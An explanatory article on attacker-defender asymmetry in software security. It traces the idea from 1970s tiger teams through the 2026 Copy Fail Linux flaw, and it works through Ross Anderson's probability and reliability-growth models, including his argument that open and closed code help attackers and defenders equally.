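# Attacker-Defender Asymmetry Models in Software Security

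## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In software security, attacker-defender asymmetry is the idea that attackers and defenders of the same program face unequal tasks. A defender has to find and repair every flaw that would let someone in, while an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. The defenders of a widely used program are usually a loose group of the vendor's programmers and testers, outside researchers who report flaws, and administrators who install the repairs. The attackers may be anyone from an intelligence service to a student. People cite the asymmetry when debating whether to publish source code and, more recently, whether AI tools that find flaws help defenders or attackers more.

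The idea long ago became a proverb. *The Wisdom and Folly of Penetration Testing*, a book chapter about companies that hire outsiders to break into their own systems, opens with one version of it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a 2026 post by the makers of the Firefox browser, gives another, that attackers "only need to find one chink in the armor". The proverb rests on two unstated assumptions, that a single flaw is enough to do damage and that a defender can be safe only by finding every flaw. The people who first put the idea into words did not believe the second assumption.

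### Where the claim comes from

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. To see whether existing machines could keep such users apart, it used "tiger teams", testers who worked as ordinary users and tried to reach information they weren't allowed to see. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the Air Force, James P. Anderson (1972) noted that no known tiger team had ever failed. He thought the tests proved little, however, because fixing the flaws a team finds gives no assurance that it found them all, and if a team does fail, the state of the system is still unknown.

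Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder reported the same run of successes in a 1975 paper, whose key pages Levchenko (2017) reprints for students in *CSE 127*. They attributed the difficulty to the "negative quality" of the requirement. A designer has to prevent all unauthorized actions, and no number of successful tests can show that all of them are prevented. Saltzer had first-hand experience of this. In *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (1974), he sent colleagues a list of the reported holes that MIT had not yet fixed on its own machine running Multics, an operating system with a strong reputation for security.

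The claim in nearly its modern form comes from Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, in *Computer Security* (1979). He described a game of wits in which the designer must find and patch all the holes and the enemy need find only one, "a rather unbalanced contest". His best evidence was Multics, which checked whether a user's request was allowed before carrying it out, and a user could change the request in between. Honeywell, the manufacturer, built a new version that corrected every implementation flaw reported by the tiger team testing the system. The team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had created. Schell added that new testers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could.

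These witnesses were not independent. Schell managed the program that paid for Anderson's study, was on the distribution list of Saltzer's memo, and took part in every break-in he described. He also had a case to make, since the Air Force had just cancelled the project he favored, a "security kernel". This is a small piece of software through which every access to data must pass. If the designers can prove the kernel correct, bugs in the rest of the system don't endanger the data. So Schell aimed his remark about the unbalanced contest at one method, which he called penetrating and patching. He thought a better design would free the defender from the contest entirely.

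A second, older root concerns what the attacker knows. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, which *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives in English. One is that a cipher system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". As Petitcolas points out on his website, the designer need not publish the method, but must treat it as public while creating it. In a good cipher only the key is secret, and the owner can change it. Software with undiscovered flaws has another secret, the location of those flaws, which the owner does not know either.

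### The life of one vulnerability

A bug is any defect in a program. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a bug that lets someone break the system's security policy, the rules about who may do what. Landwehr and colleagues (1994) count a condition as a flaw if it can lead to denial of service or to the unauthorized disclosure, destruction or modification of data.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a vulnerability in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The Record's *Nearly every Linux system built since 2017 vulnerable to 'Copy Fail' flaw* traces it to three changes that programmers made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each unremarkable alone. The last was an optimization that, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2026-005* (2026), let the kernel place its in-memory copies of files where a cryptographic routine could write. An ordinary user could use that routine to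 overwrite four bytes in the copy of a trusted program and so become administrator. The file on disk stayed the same, so security tools that check the disk did not detect the change.

Copy Fail was a zero-day for almost nine years. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch because the vendor does not yet know about it. Copy Fail was on the kernel's attack surface, the set of inputs and interfaces through which an attacker can reach a system. Anyone with an account on the machine could use the interface, but strangers on the internet could not, so an attacker first needed some access to the machine.

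Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, had an insight about how the cryptographic code handled those in-memory copies and followed it up with the firm's AI tool, Xint Code. An outside executive quoted by SC Media said the tool's search took about an hour. No record of reports can show whether anyone found the flaw before Lee. If someone did, Lee's find was a rediscovery, which means that a second party independently found the same vulnerability.

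UCLA (2026) lists the subsequent dates in a warning to its staff and students. Theori reported the flaw to the Linux security team on March 23, 2026. The kernel developers committed a fix on April 1 that reverted the 2017 change. Theori made the flaw public on April 29, and within a day anyone could download a working exploit, which is a method of using the vulnerability.

A fix in the kernel's source code protects a machine only once that machine is running it. Most users get their kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and when CERT-EU wrote its advisory, no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel. Techzine notes that nobody had alerted the distributions' shared mailing list, the usual step before disclosure. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) describes how Ubuntu first disabled the affected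 module as a stopgap, then released fixed kernels. Ubuntu's automatic updates install such a patch within 24 hours, but the machine keeps running the old kernel until someone restarts it.

An attacker had an opening at every one of these stages, but the number of people able to use it grew.

| Period | State of Copy Fail | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to March 23, 2026 | Zero-day | Anyone who found it unaided |
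| March 23 to April 1 | Developers informed, no fix | The same people, and anyone who saw the report |
| April 1 to April 29 | Fix visible in the source code, machines still exposed | Also anyone who read the fix and understood its purpose |
| April 29 until each machine restarts with a fixed kernel | Flaw and exploit both public | Anyone with an account on the machine |

On May 1 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The same day Microsoft reported only limited activity, mostly people testing the published exploit, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of 'Copy Fail' Linux Vulnerability Begins*.

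Other flaws attract many attackers sooner. Lachlan Davidson reported React2Shell, a flaw in a very common toolkit for building websites, on November 29, 2025, and the vendors released a patch on December 3. According to Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), a real public exploit was circulating about 30 hours later. Amazon, which Tenable cites, saw attempts within hours, but these used early exploits that worked only on particular configurations. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes one victim that several unconnected attackers entered at nearly the same time; the patch announcement had prompted them to attack.

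The first attack on a software flaw can come before the patch even if most attacks come after it. About twenty years ago, Ross Anderson wrote in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that most network exploits used vulnerabilities with patches already available. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time from patch to first exploitation at about minus seven days, so on average the first attack now comes before the patch. In 2018 the figure was plus 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The recent figure is compatible with Anderson's claim because it covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and it dates the first attack on each flaw, not the bulk of them. Help Net Security gives a case that fits both: at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch,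 and three more used it afterwards. Attacks can also continue for many years. In May 2026 CISA (2026) added to its catalog a Windows flaw whose identifier dates from 2008.

### The arithmetic of a surviving flaw

Suppose a program has n flaws and the defender misses each one with probability p, independently of the rest. The defender then catches any given flaw with probability 1 − p, and catches all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

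1 − (1 − p)^n.

With n = 100 and p = 0.01, a defender who catches 99 in 100 flaws on average has a 63% chance of missing at least one. Halving the miss rate lowers that chance only to 39%. To lower it to 5%, the defender could miss no more than about one flaw in 2,000.

The formula expresses the proverb in numbers, but it gives the chance that a flaw exists, not the chance that an attacker finds it. If an attacker finds each surviving flaw with probability q, the chance of a break-in becomes 1 − (1 − pq)^n. For an attacker who finds one in ten surviving flaws, that chance is 9.5%. A well-known calculation about a product with a million rare flaws addresses how large q is for an attacker with modest means.

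The 63% figure also assumes that the defender misses each flaw independently. If the defender either caught all hundred flaws or missed them all, the chance that any survived would be only 1%, but when any did, all hundred would. Real flaws do cluster. Ross Anderson recalls that the specialized processors banks use to protect cash-machine PINs went almost unexamined for years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed quickly.

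The claim also assumes that one flaw is enough for an attacker to succeed. Gaynor objects in *The worst truism in information security* that much useful defensive work removes no flaws. Sandboxing, for example, confines a program so that an attacker who breaks it must break something else too. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox. If the hundred flaws from the earlier example are split evenly between two layers, and the attacker has to defeat both, each layer keeps at least one flaw with probability 39.5%. If the layers are independent, both do with probability 16%. The chance of an open path is three quarters lower than before, even though the defender is just as careless.

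### Three questions that people confuse

Arguments about the asymmetry often go wrong because people are asking three different questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. The first is whether attackers or defenders are ahead now, the second is whether openness changes who is ahead, and the third is whether more effort on both sides changes it.

Whether attackers or defenders are ahead now depends on the program and the time. Mozilla says in one post that attackers have had the advantage so far, but also that the contest is a draw, because vendors have made browser exploits so expensive that only the richest attackers can afford them. The two descriptions are consistent if "ahead" means able to break in at some price.

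Claims about openness compare two versions of one system, one with its internals public and one with them hidden. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against secret designs, partly because many reviewers can then examine the mechanism, but a footnote records the military objection that secrecy makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected. Advocates of open-source software, most famously Eric Raymond, hold that enough reviewers will find every bug. In 2002 Ross Anderson proved that, under the standard assumptions about how software grows more reliable as testers remove bugs, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. People took this to mean that the choice never matters, which he denied. Equal help also preserves any existing gap between the two sides, so if attackers were far ahead before the system was opened, they remain just as far ahead.

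The effect of more effort depends on whether it improves the attacker's chances or the defender's chances faster. The formula above depends only on the product of p and q, so if better tools halve the defender's miss rate and double the attacker's success rate, the chance of a break-in stays at 9.5%. Mozilla expects the defender to gain more. It fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox after a search with Claude Opus 4.6 and 271 after a search with a stronger AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. It argues that the defects are finite and that cheap discovery will exhaust them. The usual term for this is depletion, a fall in the supply of findable vulnerabilities as people discover and fix them. Schell saw the opposite with Multics, where new testers found new holes and repairs added others. The 271 fixes are consistent with both views, because a search could find that many bugs whether few or many remained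 afterward.

Mozilla's search uses language models, which are programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, and then train further to answer questions, write code and operate other software. Attackers also target language models themselves. A safeguard is any training, filtering or monitoring that a developer uses to try to stop a model from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The attack surface of a language model is almost anything a person can write, whereas Copy Fail was behind a single interface that an administrator could switch off.

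The evidence comes from theory, experiments and field records, which have different weaknesses. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions. Ross Anderson compares his theorem to a result in economics that every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue. Real auctions don't, but the result helps identify which conditions to examine. In experiments, researchers can plant the flaws themselves, so they know n and can measure p, but the programs are small and the testers may not resemble real attackers. Field records cover real software and real attackers, but they contain only what somebody found and chose to report, so they omit undiscovered flaws and unnoticed break-ins. They also lag behind events. On April 30, 2026, UCLA was already passing on reports of attacks with Copy Fail, while The Record took the flaw's absence from CISA's catalog as a sign that there had been none, and CISA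 listed it the next day.

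## Why many rare flaws favor the attacker

An attacker working alone has almost no chance of finding any particular flaw in a large program. If the program has enough flaws, this hardly matters, because the attacker needs only one. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates this with a numerical example of a hypothetical contest between a part-time attacker and a government.

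### A million bugs

Anderson supposes that Windows 2000, a program of 35 million lines, has a million bugs, each with a mean time to failure (MTTF) of a billion hours. A bug's MTTF is the average amount of testing needed to find it, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. For simplicity, Anderson also assumes that an attacker can use any bug to break in. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and get the list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

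If a program has a million bugs and each turns up once in a billion hours, together they cause one failure every 1,000 hours. Paddy, the attacker, can therefore expect to find a bug in about a year. Brian, the defender, finds about 10,000 in the same year, but that is only 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is 1%. (The 2001 paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't match the testing hours it states. Anderson gave the correct figures in 2008, in the textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*.) The 2008 version also lets the defender draft 50,000 computer science graduates, for 100 million hours of testing a year. He still needs about ten years to find the attacker's bug, and by then the attacker has found nine more.

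Anderson restated the example in 2005 with a defender who spends a million hours. If a bug has an MTTF of m hours, the probability that it survives t hours of random testing is

e^(−t/m),

the standard law for single bugs, which Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, took as their starting point. With t at a million and m at a billion, 99.9% of the bugs survive. The defender has found 0.1% of them and has a 0.1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker will use. Even if he finishes all his testing and repairs before the attacker starts, about 999,000 bugs remain, and the attacker's average search grows from 1,000 hours to 1,001.

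The earlier formula for the probability of a break-in, 1 − (1 − pq)^n, leads to the same conclusion. In 1,000 hours, the attacker has only a one-in-a-million chance (q) of finding any given bug. But there are a million bugs (n), and the defender misses each one with probability 0.999 (p), so the chance of a break-in is still 63%.

The calculation also assumes that someone fixes the flaws the defender finds, which Anderson doubted. He joked that Microsoft would soon stop reading Brian's reports, and he thought government agencies had a motive not to send any. An American official who reported a flaw in Windows would protect 250 million Americans, but if the official kept quiet, the agency could spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. Smaller countries have even less reason to report, since they have fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to attack.

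### Ten bugs instead of a million

A program with ten bugs, each with an MTTF of 10,000 hours, also fails about once every 1,000 hours, so at the start it is as easy to break as Anderson's Windows. But 50,000 hours of defensive testing will find each bug with probability 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3%, and all ten with probability 93%.

| | A million rare bugs | Ten commoner bugs |
|---|---|---|
| MTTF of each bug | 1 billion hours | 10,000 hours |
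| Attacker's average search before any repairs | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Chance that 50,000 hours of testing finds a given bug | 0.005% | 99.3% |
| Testing that leaves one bug on average | 13.8 billion hours | 23,000 hours |

In general, the attacker needs m/n hours on average to find a bug, while the defender needs m × ln n hours to get down to one remaining bug on average (ln is the natural logarithm). The defender's task therefore takes n × ln n times as long as the attacker's. For the small program, that is 23 times as long, which a determined vendor can manage. For the large one, it is nearly 14 million times as long, and the 50,000 graduates would need 138 years. This ratio depends on the number of flaws, which the proverb about needing only one flaw leaves out. The hours required also depend on how rare each flaw is.

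Anderson's figures are hypothetical, and he later called the case extreme. Real programs also mix easy bugs with hard ones, which reliability growth theory accounts for. To judge which case real software resembles, security people usually ask, as Bruce Schneier did, whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each repair makes a program noticeably safer, but if they are dense, repairs accomplish next to nothing. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposes that flaws are sparse in heavily studied programs such as the Chrome browser, but that there is an enormous and growing amount of other code.

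*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered flaws. That may well be true, but the ten-bug program could have a flaw left too, so what matters is how long the next flaw takes to find. A better test is whether independent searchers find the same flaws, which they almost never would in the million-bug program. Schneier (2015), in *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?*, directed readers to a proposal of this kind by the security analyst Dan Geer, who wanted three or more teams to test the same target separately.

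If software is like Anderson's Windows example, patching barely slows the attacker down, while each published patch reveals a flaw that remains on every machine that hasn't installed it. Anderson credits Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, with the "disturbing" conclusion that finding and disclosing flaws might do more harm than good.

### Concentrating the search

Some people argue that attackers would have an advantage even with fewer bugs, because they can choose where to strike. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) compares this to the Wild West, where bandits could gather to attack any bank on the frontier while the sheriff's men had to defend them all. A software component can be trusted only as far as people have examined it. Volunteers mostly fix the failures that irritate them, and they are unlikely to study the Linux drivers for smartcards as hard as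 an enemy government might. Anderson takes one answer from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who argues that a large enough community includes somebody willing to do almost any job for little reward.

Anderson answers that concentrating on one part of a program gains the attacker nothing by itself. Brady and colleagues showed that if a program is uniform, t tests on one K-th of it test that part as thoroughly as K × t tests spread over the whole. Suppose Paddy studies only one hundredth of Windows. Each bug there turns up 100 times sooner, but there are only 10,000 of them instead of a million, so he still needs 1,000 hours to find one. Focus helps him only if he is better than Brian at choosing where to look.

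Suppose the ten-bug program has one bug in each tenth of its code, and the defender spends all 50,000 hours on nine of the tenths because the last one is dull. The defender will almost certainly remove those nine bugs. An attacker who searches the whole program will need about 10,000 hours to find the remaining one. An attacker who guesses which tenth the defender skipped will need about 1,000 hours, the same time it would take to find a first bug if the defender had done no work.

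There is some reason to think attackers guess well. Anderson noted in 2005 that many failures occur in the dull parts of a product, such as device drivers or error-handling code, perhaps because the least experienced programmers get that work. In 2020, he added in *Security Engineering* that volunteers look at interesting code such as the cryptography, while skilled spies and bounty hunters look at the drivers. His reply is right about random searches, but by his own account real searches aren't random.

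### Removing many flaws at once

Brian's basic problem is that he removes bugs one at a time, but a vendor can sometimes remove many at once. In a stack overflow, a program writes more data than an area of memory can hold and overwrites neighboring data, which can include the address of the code it should run next. Around 2005, most reported operating system vulnerabilities were related to this mistake. A compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run, can add checks that catch it. Anderson wrote that if 90% of the flaws are stack overflows and the compiler traps them all, they are perhaps a single vulnerability for modeling purposes.

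In the million-bug example, this one change would leave 100,000 bugs and lengthen the attacker's search from 1,000 hours to 10,000. A million hours of ordinary testing lengthened it by one hour, so this is a serious objection to the pessimistic reading of the model, but it doesn't fully refute it. Ten thousand hours is one year's work for the team of half a dozen that Anderson gives the attacker in his 2020 version. To lengthen the search to a million hours, the vendor would have to eliminate 99.9% of the bugs. Anderson also remarked that the industry had taken years to "sort-of-not-quite fix" stack overflows, and that new classes of flaw kept appearing.

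Similar arithmetic applies if most bugs are harmless. Suppose only 1% of the million bugs are useful to an attacker. Paddy then needs 100,000 hours to find one, and in Anderson's example he recruits 100 volunteers or trades information with other subversives. Brian is no better at finding the bugs that matter, because each is still as rare as before.

A more thorough remedy is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find nearly every flaw in it. This moves the defender from the million-bug program toward the ten-bug one, as Schell wanted his security kernel to do. In 2001 Anderson thought mass-market software was unlikely to take this approach soon, because a minimal core makes applications harder to write and vendors need to please application developers. By 2020 he was also recommending what he called the more modern approach of watching for break-ins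 and quickly fixing the flaws attackers had used.

### What a second layer is worth

Defenders can also put one barrier behind another, as Firefox does with its sandbox. If the whole system has a hundred flaws, this layering makes it less likely that any path through both layers exists. But when each layer has a million flaws, a path is practically certain to exist, and security depends on how long the attacker takes to find it.

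Suppose a system has two layers of defense, and each takes 1,000 hours of searching to break on its own. An attacker who has copies of both can study them separately, testing the inner layer as if the outer one were already broken. The search times then add up to 2,000 hours, so the second layer only doubles the work. Anyone can download a browser and study its sandbox this way.

The odds of getting through two layers multiply only when a single attempt has to beat both. If an hour-long attempt has a one in a thousand chance of getting through each layer, it has a one in a million chance of getting through both, and the attacker needs about a million hours. This holds only if getting through one layer alone doesn't help the attacker, who must have no copy to practice on and no way of telling which layer stopped an attempt. An attacker who knows that the outer layer has failed can reuse that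 flaw and start work on the inner one.

A defender who watches for break-ins can slow the attack. Suppose the attacker can reach the inner layer only on the live system, and the defender notices each break-in through the outer layer and repairs the flaw 100 hours later. The attacker then has a 9.5% chance of getting through the inner layer before the repair, and must find a new outer flaw after each failure. On average the whole attack takes about 11,500 hours, compared with 2,000 if nobody is watching. In this case, most of the second layer's value comes from the time it gives the defender to react.

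### The intruder's dilemma

The proverb also applies in reverse once the attacker is inside. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, pointed out that a defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to begin responding, so the intruder has to hide every sign. The arithmetic is the same as for surviving flaws. If an intruder leaves 20 traces and the defender independently notices each with probability 10%, the chance of noticing at least one is 88%. With three traces, the chance is 27%. Bejtlich concluded that the bigger the incident, the more likely someone is to notice it.

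He cautioned that all this depends on how much the security team can see, and that other people usually own the computers it needs to watch. Here too, failures may not be independent. The tools that missed Copy Fail all missed it for the same reason, so installing more would not have helped.

*Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a follow-up on Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog, concedes that intruders are harder to detect when they stay briefly and take little, but counts both conditions as good for the defense. That view is reasonable when the intruder is a thief who needs weeks to copy a large database. Gaynor suggests a more general standard, that defenders are winning as long as finding a flaw and using it undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth. Paddy is a hard case for both views because he wants only one short list, which is worth far more to his side than a year of his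 spare time. He can also do his 1,000 hours of searching on his own copy of Windows, so Brian has no chance of detecting him until he uses what he has found.

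## Reliability growth and the equivalence of open and closed systems

The million-bug and ten-bug programs are simple because all the bugs in each are equally rare. Real programs mix bugs that turn up every week with bugs that turn up once in thousands of years, and the mixture determines how fast testing makes a program safer. Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and remove its bugs. Engineers developed the theory for accidental failures in equipment such as mainframes and telephone exchanges. In 2002 Anderson applied it to deliberate attacks, and his result that openness helps attackers and defenders equally depends on it.

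### Adams's records of rare bugs

The data behind the theory came from Edward Adams of IBM, who published an analysis of faults in the company's software in 1984. His figures cover customers' reports from 1975 through 1980, according to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reproduce them for nine major products, with the bugs grouped by MTTF. These are the averages:

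| MTTF of the bug, in years of use | Share of all bugs | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the bugs would each affect a single user about once in 5,000 years, and IBM heard of them only because many customers ran the same software. The two classes of bugs that cause failures most often contain only 1.4% of the bugs but account for more than half of the failures, so testers make quick progress at first and very slow progress later. All nine products had nearly the same distribution, which suggested a general law. The table doesn't show how many even rarer bugs there were, because no customer had run into them.

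### From one bug to a whole program

Let ε be a bug's failure rate, which is one divided by its MTTF. The bug's chance of surviving t hours of random testing, which was e^(−t/m) in the million-bug example, becomes e^(−εt), and if it survives, it goes on causing failures at the rate ε. Its expected contribution to the program's failure rate is therefore

ε e^(−εt).

After long testing, common bugs contribute little to the expected failure rate because they are almost certainly gone, and very rare bugs contribute little because they seldom cause a failure. The largest contribution comes from a bug whose MTTF equals the testing time t, so that its failure rate ε is 1/t. Such a bug contributes 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, used this fact to show that N bugs together contribute at most N/(et),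 however common or rare they are. A program that started with 100 bugs and has had 10,000 hours of testing will therefore average at least 272 hours between failures.

They compared this limit with several sets of data. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the limit required, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty correction. For a telephone exchange, they had to guess the number of faults. The exchange's MTTF was sometimes more than ten times better than the limit and sometimes worse than it. The worse periods seem to have come when new exchanges went into service and people used the software in new ways.

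The limit describes the worst case, in which all the bugs are equally rare. For a mixture, let ρ(ε)dε be the number of bugs that start with failure rates between ε and ε + dε. Adding up their contributions gives the failure rate of the whole program:

E(t) = ∫ ε ρ(ε) e^(−εt) dε.

Now suppose that ρ(ε) = K/ε, where K is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. Every tenfold range of rarity then holds the same number of bugs, about 2.3K. There are as many with MTTFs between 100 and 1,000 hours as between 1,000 and 10,000. The ε in front of ρ cancels the ε underneath K, and the integral of e^(−εt) over all positive ε is 1/t, so

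E(t) = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

No program has bugs of every possible rarity. If the bugs' failure rates run only from a to b, the exact result is K(e^(−at) − e^(−bt))/t. This is close to K/t when t is much longer than the MTTF of the most common bug and much shorter than that of the rarest. Before this period, testers have not yet found even the easy bugs, and after it, almost no bugs remain and the failure rate drops exponentially.

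With K = 1, a program's MTTF equals the number of hours it has been tested. Safety engineers had long known that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing to reach an MTTF of 100,000 hours. Under this law, testers find 2.3 bugs between the 1,000th hour and the 10,000th, but need another 90,000 hours to find the next 2.3.

### Why bugs might follow this pattern

Brady and colleagues used a method from thermodynamics to give a general reason to expect K/t. They did the work in 1995 and 1996 and issued it as a report in 1999, after a referee pointed out the overlap with Bishop and Bloomfield. Anderson repeats the argument in the appendices of his papers.

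The first half of the argument is sound. If testers only remove bugs and never add any, the failure rate E(t) can't rise over time. By time t, it has been at least E(t) throughout testing, so testers have already found at least t × E(t) bugs. That product can't exceed the number of bugs the program started with, so E(t) is at most k/t for some constant k.

The second half is the claim that t × E(t) stays close to this maximum over a wide range of t. This range covers values of t, counted in tests, that are well above the initial number of bugs and well below the number of different inputs the program can process. Brady and colleagues reason that a shortfall that shrinks quickly with t makes a difference of only about one bug, while one that shrinks slowly is practically constant. They add that the observable bugs will follow K/ε even if the original ones didn't, because testing has already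 removed any surplus of common bugs and a surplus of extremely rare ones will almost never be found.

Anderson's million-bug program is a counterexample to the K/t law. At one test an hour, 10 million hours gives ten times as many tests as there are bugs but covers a negligible fraction of the inputs that Windows can receive, so the law should apply. Under the law, t × E(t) would be constant, but it rises from about 9,900 after 10 million hours to about 90,000 after 100 million, almost in proportion to t, because the failure rate has hardly fallen. Whether a program follows K/t therefore depends on how widely its bugs differ in rarity, which can be determined only from data.

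The data are mixed. Brady and colleagues cite Adams's table as good support. Its classes each cover the same ratio of MTTFs, so K/ε would put equal numbers of bugs in every class. The two classes with the longest MTTFs come fairly close, with 33.4% and 28.2% of the bugs. But from an MTTF of 50 years down, each class holds less than half as many bugs as the class with the next longer MTTF. *Software reliability*, a report on an experiment that ran programs repeatedly on random inputs, gives better support. The logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as the experimenters corrected errors, which is what K/t implies.

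A table in Littlewood and Strigini (1993), *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, provides evidence against K/t. It covers a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold over that period, but the estimated MTTF grew less than fourfold. Under K/t, both would have grown by the same factor.

### How the difficulty factor cancels

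The difficulty factor, λ, is how many times harder a flaw is to find without access to the source code or other internals. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. To someone without access, a bug with failure rate ε behaves like one with rate ε/λ. If neither side has access, the failure rate after t hours of testing is

∫ (ε/λ) ρ(ε) e^(−εt/λ) dε = (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t.

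This is the same as for an open system. Hiding the code makes each hour of the attacker's work λ times less productive, but it has done the same to the defenders' testing, which has left more bugs behind. (The main text of Anderson's papers gives E as a plain sum of survival probabilities. That sum counts the surviving bugs, and each must be multiplied by its failure rate for the result to come out as K/t.)

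The factor cancels only if it applies to both sides. Suppose K = 1, λ = 5 and the defenders have tested for 10,000 hours.

| Who has the source code | What the defenders' testing is worth, in hours with access | Attacker's average time to the next flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Neither side | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Only the defenders | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
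| Only the attacker | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

Openness by itself makes no difference here, but unequal access to the code changes the attacker's task by a factor of up to 25. Defenders could be worst off if someone stole the code of a product that its users had tested only from the outside.

Anderson argues that a commercial product can be treated as one where neither side has the source, even though the vendor always does. The vendor has few testers of its own, while tens of thousands of outsiders may try a large product before its final release. Suppose 50 employees test for 1,000 hours each. If λ is as high as 100, their work equals 5 million hours of outside testing. If 20,000 outsiders use the product for 40 hours a week, they will pass that total in the seventh week.

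This answer depends on outsiders doing most of the testing. If insiders test for A hours and outsiders for B, the attacker needs (A + B)/K hours to find a flaw in an open system and (λA + B)/K hours in a closed one. With A and B both at 5,000, K = 1 and λ = 5, closing the code raises the attacker's search from 10,000 hours to 30,000. So for a fixed amount of testing, closing the code never helps the attacker in this model and may hinder him a good deal. An advocate of openness has to argue that publishing the code brings in more or better testers, or leads to better code in the first place.

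### When the failure rate does not follow K/t

The cancellation also requires the failure rate to be exactly proportional to 1/t. For any mixture of bugs, a closed program tested for t hours without access fails at the rate E(t/λ)/λ. With λ = 5 and 50,000 hours of testing, the two simple programs give very different results from the one that follows K/t.

| Program | Flaws an attacker finds per million hours, if open | If closed to both sides |
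|---|---|---|
| A million rare bugs | 1,000 | 200 |
| Bugs of mixed rarity, K = 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Ten commoner bugs | 7 | 74 |

Source access would barely help the defenders of the million-bug program, whose testing achieves almost nothing, but it would speed up the attacker fivefold. Defenders of the ten-bug program can remove nearly all the bugs if they have the source. Without it, their 50,000 hours of testing are only as effective as 10,000 hours with it, and each bug has a 37% chance of surviving. Openness is therefore better than secrecy only when defenders can remove nearly all the bugs. The K/t law lies on the boundary between the cases that favor openness and those that favor secrecy.

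A program is on the side of that boundary where secrecy helps the defender if t × E(t), the ratio of testing time to MTTF, is still rising. In Littlewood and Strigini's table, the ratio is about 35 one fifth of the way through testing and 70 at the end. If λ were 5, the closed version of that system would fail half as often as the open one. They report consistently seeing the same diminishing returns in their other work. Still, the table covers one program and counts failures of every kind, most of which may have been useless to an attacker. It gives good reason to doubt that openness helps attackers and defenders exactly equally, but only weak support for keeping code secret.

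### Slow repairs and new code

Anderson acknowledges that the equivalence assumes there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent and come from the same distribution, testers find them at random, and someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. He then describes more than a dozen ways real systems break the symmetry between open and closed.

Slow repair may be the most important. Adams reported that IBM fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time customers reported it. Bishop and Bloomfield found that, in a simple case where each bug must cause d failures before anyone corrects it, the limit on the failure rate is d times higher. The K/t law likewise becomes dK/t. With K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker would need 1,250 hours to find a flaw if the vendor waits for the eighth report, compared with 10,000 if it acts on the first. That difference is larger than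 the estimated λ of 3 to 5 could make.

Whether open projects repair flaws faster is a separate question. Anderson suggests that their maintainers may take more pride in the work, while a paid team is easier to coordinate. Companies can still be slow, however. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

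Delays can also hurt open systems. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can read the Linux source to see whether it applies there. To check Windows, an attacker has to build test cases and study how Windows responds, which takes longer. K/t describes the long run, not the weeks after such a discovery, when attackers of an open system have a head start and its defenders have not yet shipped a fix.

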